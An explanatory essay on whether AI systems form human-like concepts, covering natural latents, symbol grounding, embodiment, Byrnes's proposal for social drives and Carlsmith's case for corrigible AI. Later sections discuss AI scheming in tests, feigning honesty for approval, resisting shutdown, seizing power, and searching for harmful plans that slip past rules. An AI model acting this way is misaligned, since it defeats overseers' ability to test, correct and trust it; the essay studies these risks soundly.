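The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has a more specific reason to expect a match, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is roughly that the world contains a limited stock of good concepts, and that a wide variety of minds will find them. For example, the many trees on Earth have so much in common that any observer who paid attention to them, even an alien, would find it useful to group them together.

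In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that babies need only a few examples to learn a word. They infer that a baby must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before hearing the word. They also cite evidence that networks from different developers have similar representations. The best-known claim of this sort is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Sotala raised a difficulty for the hypothesis. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a third island, besides the one they left and the one they are heading for, and tracking its position against the stars. This island sometimes doesn't exist, so some anthropologists were wrong to take it for a refuge in case of trouble. The navigators had great trouble with maps drawn from above. Both groups were human and on the same ocean, but their different tools and tasks gave them concepts that the other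 group could barely follow.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that values and tasks affect which concepts a mind uses but not which ones are available. They think the available concepts are more or less discrete, so a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but it won't have a slightly different version of it. Even if they are right, an AI with other interests could still lack concepts that people need, and these defenders accept that indifference to something has much the same effect as having no data about it.

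### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell formalize part of the hypothesis. A latent variable, or latent, is something a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly, like the temperature behind the movements of gas molecules. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make exactly the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use completely different latents to do it. As Quine pointed out, two agents who agree on predictions don't necessarily agree on what lies behind them. Their theorem identifies the latents for which some agreement is still guaranteed.

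A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. Under *mediation*, the two parts are independent of each other once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\;P[X_2\mid\Lambda].$$

Under *redundancy*, either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$, or nearly enough:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\epsilon,\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about $\Lambda$ after seeing one part, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

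If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. This is easiest to see when $\epsilon$ is zero. Alice can then compute her latent from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and she always gets the same answer. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so Alice's two answers must be independent too. But they are always equal, and two quantities can be both equal and independent only if they don't vary. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's has only one possible value.

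### A thousand coin flips

*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an introduction to the theory, illustrates this with a biased die, and a coin works the same way. Someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times. Alice's latent is the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads. Bob predicts the flips with a large neural network that nobody understands. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 flips and $X_2$ the other 500.

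The bias meets both conditions. If Alice knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, seeing the first half of the flips doesn't help her predict the second. She can also estimate the bias from either half alone by counting heads, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/500}\approx0.02$. This wouldn't work with two single flips, because one flip gives her very little information about the bias.

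Suppose Bob's network left out the bias and was in the same internal state for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time as for one that lands heads 70% of the time. Given that state, the second half might have about 150 heads or about 350. Seeing 350 in the first half would show which coin it was, so the halves would not be independent given Bob's state, and the state would fail to mediate. To mediate, it has to contain the bias, at least to about the precision with which the halves reveal it. A researcher who finds activations that make the halves independent therefore knows that those activations somehow encode the bias, perhaps along with much else. Bob's latent contains the same information as the bias only if his latent is natural too.

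The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. If Bob's latent fails mediation by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and Alice's fails redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about hers. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this bound for someone who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median (essentially whether heads or tails was more common), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. The bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

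They also prove the converse, that among latents satisfying mediation, only natural ones have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, or $X_2$, since either trivially mediates. The guarantee holds for both choices only if Alice can compute her latent from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### How far the guarantee reaches

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Temperature is a good one, because any fair-sized chunk of a gas at equilibrium reveals it, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common. Natural latents are harder to find for most words. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* concedes that everyday concepts like "car" and "tree" probably require more complicated structures built from several latents. Even for "dog", the two parts have to be large random groups of dogs rather than two individual dogs, since one individual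 may have three legs.

The requirement that the agents' predictions agree is stricter than it looks. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the theory's developers, describes a line that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the line delivers the message perfectly, while the other is almost certain that the output is random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, or one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, tiny compared with a million, yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole message and the second agent's is empty.

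This limits the theorem, though perhaps not seriously in practice. The two agents disagree about something quite basic, and some readers thought their concepts *ought* to differ. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* notes that agents whose predictions differ could in principle settle the matter by experiment. The developers also found a way to construct latents that still works when predictions differ slightly, though they call the bound mediocre because it weakens as the number of variables grows.

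### Trees and betrayal

Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they start to use human concepts. He thought sufficiently intelligent systems would eventually find better, alien concepts, but guessed that a system ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts people can understand.

A critic objected that this treats concepts as if they fell on a single scale from worse to better, with human concepts somewhere on it. If concepts vary in many ways, an AI could match people's predictions using concepts nothing like theirs. People might also be unable to imagine some groupings that are as useful as "tree", and so would never notice that they lack them.

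Others answered that the world largely fixes a concept like "tree". The critic's side granted that this might be mostly true of trees, but argued that "betrayal" depends on how human minds work, and that most of what people value involves concepts of that kind. The others replied that early AI systems, at least, will have to deal with people, so human behaviour is part of the world they have to predict. Betrayal, on this view, is as much a pattern in human behaviour as trees are in a landscape.

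The two sides disagreed about image networks, whose low-level concepts, such as edges and curves, look familiar but whose high-level concepts are strange. Defenders of convergence thought the strange ones were just bad concepts that were good enough for a narrow training task. The critic proposed comparing them with small children's concepts. If the networks' concepts are merely worse than an adult's, children should have similarly bad ones, whereas if children's concepts are bad in a different way, concepts can develop along more than one path.

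The reply about betrayal seems right but incomplete. An AI that works with people will predict them badly if it has no idea when they will feel betrayed. But to predict them, it needs a concept of what people *react to* as betrayal, which is different from betrayal itself because people react to false rumours and not to betrayals they never discover. The AI might represent both the act and the reaction, and anyone who wants it to avoid the act would still have to work out which representation is the right one.

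### Which value-laden concepts qualify

The theorem's conditions help to sort these cases, although nobody has proved that any moral concept meets them. Death comes close. Either the heart or the brain alone is usually enough to tell whether someone is alive, so redundancy holds quite well. Severe pain is also a reasonable candidate. It shows both in a person's face during one minute and in how they move during the next, and it explains much of what the two have in common. Mild or hidden pain fails redundancy because it doesn't show in either.

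"Consent" does worse because an observer may need two separate facts to judge a case. If someone says yes an hour after being threatened, the yes alone looks like consent, and the threat alone doesn't reveal what the person said. Recognizing a betrayal similarly requires knowing about both a promise and an act that breaks it. Choosing different parts sometimes helps, such as the whole episode and its aftermath, but only if the aftermath shows what happened.

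The approach that works for dogs also works for the general idea of betrayal. If a vast collection of novels, letters and court cases were split at random into two halves, either half would show what people usually mean by the word. That usual meaning is therefore a plausible natural latent, and an AI that predicted both halves as well as people do would probably have to encode it. This is the strongest support the theorem offers for Clark's bet. The support doesn't extend to a case unlike anything in the collection, such as a new way for an AI to mislead the people who rely on it. If neither half settles whether that is a betrayal, the answer isn't part of the natural latent, and two agents could agree about every story in the collection and still disagree about the new case.

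## The view that human concepts need a human-like body and human-like drives

A large enough collection of stories would teach an AI how people use the word "betrayal". Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that this amounts to having the concept. People form concepts out of what they have seen, done and felt, and an AI that only reads has no such experience. This doubt contains three claims that people often run together, although each would require an engineer to copy something different:

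- Concepts need senses. The engineer would have to give the AI cameras, microphones or something similar, and link its words to what comes in through them. The senses need not be very human.
- Concepts need a human-like moving body. The AI would have to reach, walk and handle things, either as a robot or in a detailed simulation, with something like human hands.
- Concepts need human-like feelings and drives. The AI would need something like its own pain, hunger or wish for company, whether or not it had limbs.

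Moving and feeling can occur separately, since a factory robot moves but feels nothing, while a completely paralysed person still feels a great deal. An argument that human concepts need one may therefore not support the claim that they need the other. The requirement for senses is also by far the easiest to meet, since many AI models already take in pictures and sound.

### The Chinese dictionary

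The best-known argument that a computer needs senses to understand symbols comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asks how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer, and not only to the people who read them. He imagines having to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, and you would never find out what any of them refer to. Codebreakers manage something similar with ancient scripts, but they already speak a language and know the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn a first language this way, and adds in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature would not help.

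His solution is to ground some words in perception and build the rest out of them. A neural network learns which features of retinal images distinguish horses from donkeys and other animals, and connects the word "horse" to them. "Stripes" gets its meaning the same way. A learner that then reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes can recognise the first zebra it sees.

Learners need a source other than definitions for only some words. If a dictionary defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large", a learner has to get at least one of the two from somewhere else. The same is true of every circle of definitions, however long. Once the learner understands a word in each circle, they can learn the rest of the dictionary from its definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats the size of this starting vocabulary as a problem in graph theory.

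Even if Harnad's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a system needs much of a body. He set movement aside, though he expected it to matter as much as the senses, and his scheme has no role for drives. He also thought ungrounded symbols were a problem for models of the human mind but not for AI in general, because a program can be useful without understanding anything.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's target was symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and not neural networks. But language models are neural networks that learn from text, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still applies the argument to text. The success of lining up English and Mandarin word vectors suggests that Harnad underestimated how much the relations between words reveal. A learner on his merry-go-round could discover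 that one word is related to another roughly as "king" is to "queen", without knowing what either word meant. This success doesn't refute Harnad, though, because it resembles the codebreaker's case, where somebody already understands one of the languages.

### Thinking as partial re-enactment

In Harnad's scheme, perception supplies the meaning of symbols. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, makes the stronger claim that concepts consist of stored perception. When someone sees a dog, the brain's visual areas enter a certain state. Attention selects part of that state, such as the shape of the muzzle, and memory stores it. The areas for hearing, touch and action store memories in the same way. Memories of the same kind of thing together form what Barsalou calls a simulator. Thinking about dogs when none are around means running the simulator, which partly reactivates the brain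 areas that were active when the person saw, heard and handled dogs.

The re-enactment is only partial. People store components of experience, such as green, hot or the sound of purring, and can recombine them to represent things they have never encountered.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed wiring that could do this. As *The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self* explains, separate areas of the cortex first process sight, sound and movement, then send signals to shared hubs called convergence-divergence zones. During learning, a hub links the patterns that reach it together. Later, a bark alone can activate the hub, which sends signals back to those areas and reactivates the patterns for how the dog looks and for throwing it a ball. The paper draws on this idea to give the humanoid robot iCub a representation of its own body, so engineers can copy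 at least the general scheme.

Barsalou's opponents hold that the brain translates perception into a separate code, in which the symbol for a dog resembles a dog no more than the word does. Barsalou calls such symbols amodal, meaning that they belong to no particular sense, and argues that they would be redundant. To understand an amodal symbol for "dog", the brain would have to call up memories of dogs, and those memories would already supply the meaning. He also cites evidence that damage to the visual system disrupts people's thinking about things they know mainly by sight, such as birds. This is good evidence that vision contributes to these concepts in people, but the brain could also use an amodal code.

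Mitchell and Clement (1999) objected that Barsalou's simulators seem to become amodal in the end. The objection is fair, because a representation general enough to cover every dog, seen or heard, may no longer belong to any one sense. They also found his account of abstract terms extremely limited.

Barsalou also classed many neural networks as amodal, because their random starting values make it arbitrary which internal pattern comes to represent a given input. But only the coordinates are arbitrary, since a trained network still tends to represent similar things with similar patterns. The symbols Barsalou criticised have no such similarities built in. So for matching concept spaces, a network that learns from pictures is closer to his theory than his classification suggests.

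### From hands to abstract ideas

Re-enactment is harder to imagine for an abstract concept like consent than for a concrete one like dog. Barsalou responds that people also store what they notice in their own minds, such as comparing two things or feeling happy, and that an abstract concept combines these inner events with physical ones. The concept of consent might combine hearing someone say yes with remembering what it is like to be willing.

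The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract things through bodily ones, which they called conceptual metaphor, and that everyday phrases show this. On their account, people say that prices "rise" because a pile gets higher as someone adds to it, and they call a friend "warm" because small children feel affection and body heat together when somebody holds them. Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez extended the idea to mathematics. They argued that the logic of sets is based on experience with containers. A marble in a cup is also in the box that holds the cup, and in the same way every member of a set also belongs to any larger set that includes it. They also argued that people think of numbers as points along a path and of addition as taking steps.

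If abstract concepts come from bodily experience, a creature with a different body might have different ones. A creature that had always lived in weightlessness would have little reason to connect "more" with "up". But phrases like "prices rose" are better evidence of how people came to think about prices than of what they need in order to think about them now. An economist can reason about a price rise without picturing a growing pile, and an AI might learn the same reasoning from economists.

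Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, argues that even dividing the world into separate objects requires movement. He thinks a brain that received nothing from birth except a video camera's signal would not do so, even if the camera were shown all the natural scenes in the world. A robot that moves can be wrong about where it is and what surrounds it, but it can take for granted the commands it has just issued, such as to turn left, and measure everything else against them. It can also test its concepts. For example, it can try putting things in objects that might be containers, and keep the concept of a container if it makes the results of its actions easier to describe.

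Ordinary image classifiers recognise dogs and chairs without ever moving. This doesn't refute Windridge, because people chose the categories and labelled the pictures. But his argument requires only a body that can act on things, and a machine with wheels and a gripper would be enough. It is also more convincing for the concept of a container than for betrayal, which doesn't seem to depend much on having hands. People mind betrayal because of how it feels and what it does to a relationship, so an AI that lacks the concept is more plausibly missing human-like drives than a human-like body.

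### How an innate drive could find the right concept

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has made the most detailed proposal for copying human drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that somebody has discovered how the human cortex learns and has built a "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns the same way. This AGI uses reinforcement learning, so its programmers must write a reward function, the code that determines what counts as reward. The human reward function consists of innate drives. It rewards eating when hungry, for example, and indirectly leads to compassion and respect for norms. Byrnes considers the choice of reward function by far the most important way for programmers to influence such an AI.

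Social drives are hard to specify because of a version of Harnad's problem. In Byrnes's view, the cortex learns everything a person knows from scratch, as a vast number of unlabelled patterns. The brain might in effect record that pattern 40,112 usually accompanies pattern 7,305. One of these patterns means "my friend is in pain", and a drive to care about friends has to respond to that one. But the genes that build the drive cannot specify which pattern it is, because the pattern is learned during life and differs from brain to brain. A programmer who wants a learning machine to care about people's pain faces the same difficulty.

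Byrnes thinks the brain gets around this through interoception, sensing the body's own state. The brain has innate signals for some of its own feelings, so it can learn which patterns accompany them. If a pattern that accompanies a person's own distress becomes active while they are attending to someone else, it probably represents the other person's distress, and an innate drive can respond to it.

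He describes two drives of this sort. *Sympathy Reward* makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. Sympathy Reward alone would make a powerful AI dangerous, because the AI might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. *Approval Reward* makes people feel good when a friend or someone they admire thinks well of them. They begin to imagine how those they admire would judge them, even when nobody is watching, and in time they take pride in being honest or helpful. This pride restrains sympathy, since someone proud of respecting other people's wishes won't drug them for their own good.

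To give an AI these drives, its programmers would have to do three things:

1. Find the AI's concepts of human emotions and label them. The AI could have human-like emotions of its own and use the brain's method. Alternatively, it could form the concepts by watching many hours of video, and the programmers could then look for them inside it. Byrnes leans towards the second approach.
2. Make sure that the AI uses these concepts when it deals with people. Detectors for faces and speech could signal that a person is present, and the AI could get a small reward for paying attention.
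3. Connect the concepts to reward. Video is enough for sympathy, but an AI can only experience approval if somebody judges it, so people would also have to talk to it, give it problems and tell it when it had done well.

Byrnes's proposal does not require arms or legs, because it concerns only what a learner cares about. That depends on the reward function, whereas a body affects what the learner observes. He warns, however, that human drives have always come with a human body, a human culture and a human pace of growing up, and that the same drives might lead to different behaviour without them.

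His programme gives weaker support to the claim that *concepts* need feelings. On his account, an AI that watches videos would form a concept of pain because the concept helps predict what people do, but it would not mind the pain without the human-like drive. He is also unsure whether the AI would have to feel human-like emotions itself to have some of the motivations he wants.

### What Byrnes has not solved

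Byrnes presents his ideas as notes in great need of scrutiny, and nobody has tested them on an AI of the kind he has in mind. He considers three ways to label the emotion concepts, and all of them would benefit from a detailed model of how human emotions work, which doesn't exist. It is also unclear whom the AI would care about. People feel for their families and not for bacteria, but they disagree about flies. An AI could mistakenly ignore people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

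Another problem with approval is that an AI can win it by only seeming honest. Byrnes expects this to be easier to learn than being honest, because seeming honest predicts the other person's reaction more directly. He prefers to start from something the learner already enjoys. A man who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and so comes to take pride in knowing about wine. Likewise, an AI that hated confusion and loved understanding things might admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and come to take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes admits that this would be a strange and convoluted way to make an honest machine.

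He also worries about the imbalance of power between people and a far more intelligent AI. People may be honest partly because they always run some risk of being caught, and such an AI might run no such risk. He argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue and concludes that some kinds of pride would persist despite this imbalance, but not automatically.

The labels that tell the AI what is good or bad may also become unreliable. Suppose the programmers' system labels people as suffering when they wince. If the AI keeps learning from these labels, it may eventually invent a drug that stops people wincing without stopping the pain, and the labels will then mislead it. If the programmers stop the updates early, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing, and what it learned from the old labels may no longer mean what the programmers intended. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable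 and has no solution. His favourite overall plan relies on human-like drives. He writes that he hates it and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives he can think of seem worse.

### Is the body a cause of the concept or a part of it?

The philosopher Aaron Sloman thinks that researchers have overstated the importance of bodies in general. In *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009), he grants that a robot that perceives and acts in the world must have a body, but calls this a tautology. In his view, people draw more interesting conclusions from it by adding false premises, such as that intelligence requires a particular type of body, or that all thinking is about sensing and moving. He adds that work with physical robots forces researchers to solve too many problems at once, and that they have neglected the abstract features of the environment that any animal or robot has to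 learn about. For instance, a cup can hold water because of its shape, whether a creature lifts it with a hand or a trunk.

Sloman's criticism is an objection to requiring a human-like body, but not to requiring senses of some kind. Chalmers (2024) challenges the second requirement in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He starts from a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, about a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be certain that he existed. The floating man has senses, even if he isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines an AI that has never had any and that spends its time proving theorems about prime numbers.

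Chalmers finds no reason why a thinker without senses would be impossible. Perception is widely accepted as a possible part of a concept like "red", but is much less plausible as part of "two". He reports that most researchers now believe people use both sensory and amodal (non-sensory) representations, and that the evidence strongly favours amodal ones for abstract subjects like mathematics. He notes that even Barsalou allows that an AI might have amodal concepts. Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview and not a decisive argument, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that *all* concepts need senses.

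He accepts that a thinker without senses could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and arguably not "walking" or "dancing" either. But language would help a good deal. An AI that reads about Barack Obama can think about him, because the writers had some connection to him and passed it on through their words. This also partly answers Harnad, because the people who wrote his dictionary had seen horses, so it isn't sealed off from the world. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, suggest that if systems trained on text, pictures and sound have similar concept spaces, this may be because all the data come from human beings living in human conditions on Earth. An AI could then inherit some of the influence of the human body without having one, as Clark suggested.

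Much of the disagreement depends on whether the body is the usual cause of a concept or part of it. Many children learn to ride a bicycle with training wheels, but the wheels aren't part of the skill, and a child who learns another way can ride just as well. Chalmers mentions an imaginary being that is internally identical to a person who has lost their senses, but that has only just come into existence and never had any. If that being can think about dogs, then seeing dogs is only the usual way to acquire the concept, and an AI might acquire it another way, such as by training on human records. If seeing is part of the concept, an AI can't acquire it by reading alone. The metaphors that Lakoff and Johnson collected fit the view that the body is the usual cause at least as well as the view that it is part of the concept. Barsalou's evidence from brain damage suggests that vision is part of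 people's concept of a bird, but it doesn't show what a different kind of mind would need.

For values, the important item on Chalmers's list is "painful". A defender of embodiment can reply that an AI without feelings would have only a concept of pain borrowed from people, which works as long as people have already settled which things hurt. Faced with a new kind of humiliation, a person can imagine being the victim, while the AI would have to infer from older cases whether it hurts. Chalmers discusses a similar question about Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. He thinks that finally seeing red might not let a perfect reasoner in her position answer any new questions, but might well make some questions easier for an ordinary human. If pain is similar, feeling pain makes it easier to judge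 what hurts people, but an AI that reasons well enough from human testimony could do without the feeling.

### Unwanted drives

Human drives also produce cruelty, and a faithful copy of them would too. Byrnes says nobody should copy them all, and gives bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst as examples of what to leave out. He would also omit what he describes as the counterparts of sympathy and approval that apply to enemies. One makes it pleasant to see enemies suffer, and the other makes people want to pick fights.

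Status-seeking is harder to remove, and leaving it in could be dangerous, because a very powerful AI that mainly wanted admiration could get it by brainwashing everyone. Byrnes doubts that evolution could have given people an innate drive specifically for status, since the idea is too abstract for genes to pick out. He thinks that status-seeking grows out of Approval Reward, as do pride in one's principles and respect for norms, so a programmer who removed Approval Reward to prevent status-seeking would also remove the source of the other two. One reader suspected that even people who pride themselves on pursuing the truth choose what to argue about by unconsciously calculating the effect on their status. Byrnes replied that people sometimes stand up for a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. This shows that people's pride in their principles doesn't always serve their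 status, but it doesn't show that a programmer would know how to produce the pride without the status-seeking.

If having a concept requires having the matching feeling, leaving cruel drives out of an AI creates a problem. An AI that took no pleasure in others' suffering would have only an outsider's concept of cruelty, yet it needs to recognise cruelty in order to avoid it. If an outsider's concept is good enough for cruelty, it may be good enough for kindness too. One could answer that understanding cruelty requires the victim's feelings, not the torturer's. This is plausible for cruelty but less so for revenge or envy, which are hard to understand without some idea of their appeal.

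## The view that safe AI does not need human-like concepts

An AI with only an outsider's concept of revenge might still be safe, as long as it never does anything terrible. In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended a general version of this idea. He notes in the essay that he was about to start a job at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but that he speaks only for himself and the company's communications staff had not reviewed the essay.

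Carlsmith calls a motivation "human-like" if it is made of human-like concepts, whether or not any human has it. An AI that wanted only more paperclips would have a human-like motivation in this sense, as long as it understood paperclips the way people do.

### The argument he answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods of building AI lead to disaster. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument like this:

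1. An AI trained with anything like current methods will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is basically worthless to people.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and optimise it very hard for those drives.
4. So if people build superintelligence this way, the result will be a worthless world.

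Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want sex and tasty food. Pursuing these generally helped people leave descendants until they invented condoms and ice cream.

Carlsmith isn't sure about the first step, because a language model learns what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in its training, so those concepts are available when its motives form. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. He grants that understanding a concept is different from caring about it, and he finds it plausible that the motives will turn out strange anyway. In a December 2025 talk, after he had joined Anthropic, he read out a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, which kept repeating garbled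 phrases about "illusions" and "marinade". He thought it unclear what to make of this, but said it gave him a sense of an alien mind that might betray you.

Carlsmith therefore supposes that the first step is true and asks what follows. He thinks the second step is a new form of an old argument that human value is fragile. On that argument, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might, if it optimised hard enough, fill the universe with endless copies of one pleasant moment. He accepts this for what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one that people would trust to shape the whole future without correction. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build a sovereign, because even one with perfect values would take over the world, since that would be the surest way to get what it valued.

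He would rather have AI that is "corrigible", which here roughly means that it follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He mainly has in mind systems of intermediate ability, which could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe.

### Honesty and "schmonesty"

A corrigible AI with alien motives will behave oddly on some inputs. Carlsmith replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that the AI may not encounter those inputs, and that odd behaviour need not be an attempt to seize power. He compares the AI to an image classifier. Doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool the classifier, so it evidently doesn't see cats as people do, but it can still be reliable enough on ordinary photographs, including ones unlike those it learned from.

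He then imagines two AIs. One cares about honesty, which keeps it from lying to gain power. The other cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is safe too if the two concepts still agree in the dangerous cases that actually arise. People already rely on this kind of overlap between their concepts. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched act is honest, but that alone is no reason to expect Bob to cheat where Sally wouldn't.

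How accurate an AI's concept needs to be may also depend on how the AI uses it. Carlsmith suspects that recognising an unfamiliar cat takes a less accurate concept than producing the most cat-like image possible, because the second task pushes the concept to its extreme. A rule against lying is more like recognition. The AI checks whether an action involves lying and, if so, rejects it. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even its own. It would refuse to lie now even if it foresaw that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later.

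Even an AI that did look for the "schmonest" action would not obviously want to take over the world. Any long-term goal makes power useful, but a preference for a certain kind of action doesn't by default. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules of conduct lead to catastrophe.

### Where the reply is weakest

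The comparison with cats leaves out a problem that Carlsmith discusses elsewhere in the essay. People will want AI that pursues long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and those goals will conflict with its rules. An AI that is forbidden to lie then has a reason to look for a plan that is just as harmful but doesn't quite count as lying. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem.

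Suppose that a rule based on schmonesty rejects 999 out of every 1,000 dishonest plans. A single dishonest plan then has a 0.1% chance of getting through, but if the AI considers 1,000 of them and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$. So even a rule that only filters plans is more likely to let a dishonest one through when something else is searching for plans that pass.

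Carlsmith has two answers. The first is that developers can limit what the AI is able to do, so that it has few harmful plans to choose from. The second is that if the AI makes money only because someone told it to, a flaw in its concept of following instructions may weaken its pursuit of money along with its obedience, which would make it less useful but not rogue. The second answer works for a general flaw, but it doesn't help if the AI follows most instructions well and misunderstands one prohibition.

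It is also difficult to decide how much weight an AI should give a rule. With too little weight, the AI will break the rule when the stakes are high, but if the rule is absolute, the AI may focus excessively on tiny risks of breaking it.

Carlsmith is also very worried about scheming, where an AI behaves well in tests because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave, which image classifiers don't do. Even without scheming, developers can safely test an AI only in situations where it has no real opportunity to go rogue, and must then trust it in situations where it does. Carlsmith thinks they may be able to keep the two kinds of situation similar, for example by continuing to check a random sample of the AI's real work. But he concedes that alien concepts make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He thinks relying on alien AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous,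 and wants earlier AI systems to help find an alternative.

His plan also relies on human-like concepts more than the schmonesty example suggests. Its last step is to give the AI instructions that rule out rogue behaviour, and people write instructions in human terms. An AI told not to resist shutdown must know what people would count as resisting. Carlsmith's view therefore allows strange concepts in an AI's motives, but the AI must still understand the human ones.

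### Objections from readers

One reader replied that it is a mistake to ask how good behaviour generalises when the AI is very smart. An AI that only seeks reward will behave well as long as it can't escape people's control, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do once it can. This is a serious objection to trusting tests, but it isn't an argument for human-like concepts, because a reward-seeker that understood honesty perfectly would be just as dangerous.

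Another reader doubted that current training would make an AI care deeply about rules. People follow rules largely because they like to think of themselves as people who do, much as in Byrnes's account of pride. Developers mostly train AI to get things done, so the AI would aim at results and hold the rules only superficially. This reader would prefer a single goal from which obedience follows, such as keeping the person it works for in control. An AI with roughly this goal might even want to correct its own version of it.

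A third pointed to the word "anyone" in the book's title. One developer's safe AI doesn't stop another developer from building a dangerous one.

### Learning the machine's concepts

If people and machines do have different concepts, another option is to translate between them. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) illustrates the problem with the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. Been Kim, who is Korean, says she would have to explain a lot about Korean culture before an outsider really understood it. The outsider would have to learn a new concept, since no combination of familiar ones quite fits.

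She thinks people need to do the same with machines. Some of what people value may have no counterpart in a machine's concepts, and a machine's unexpected behaviour is likely to come from concepts that people lack.

Kim and her colleagues tried this with chess. They searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for internal patterns that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in those it rejected. They kept only patterns that another program could learn and that human games did not explain well. Four top grandmasters then tried some positions, saw AlphaZero's moves for them, and tried new positions that called for the same concepts. Kim reports that all four improved, though none learned every concept. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a lasting positional advantage, and the grandmasters could make sense of the sacrifice afterwards.

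This is good evidence that experts can learn at least some concepts from a machine. But chess has clear winners, so the grandmasters had reason to take AlphaZero's strange moves seriously. If an AI had an unfamiliar concept of consent, no comparable result would show whether the concept was an insight or a mistake.

### A new word for a concept

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such concepts. They assume that human and machine concepts differ even where they look alike, and expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people.

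Their method adds a word $w$ to a language model's vocabulary and gives it a vector $E_w$, like the vector of any other word. The researchers write prompts $x$ that contain the new word, such as "Give me a $w$ answer", and pair each with a response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a response $y_r$ that doesn't. They then adjust the new vector, and nothing else, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x,y_c,y_r)\right],$$

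the average of a loss that is lower when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. Since the rest of the model stays the same, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

People can use a new word to communicate a human concept to a model. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the Gemma model nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of having found the right number was about 20%. A new word for diverse answers made its guesses much more varied.

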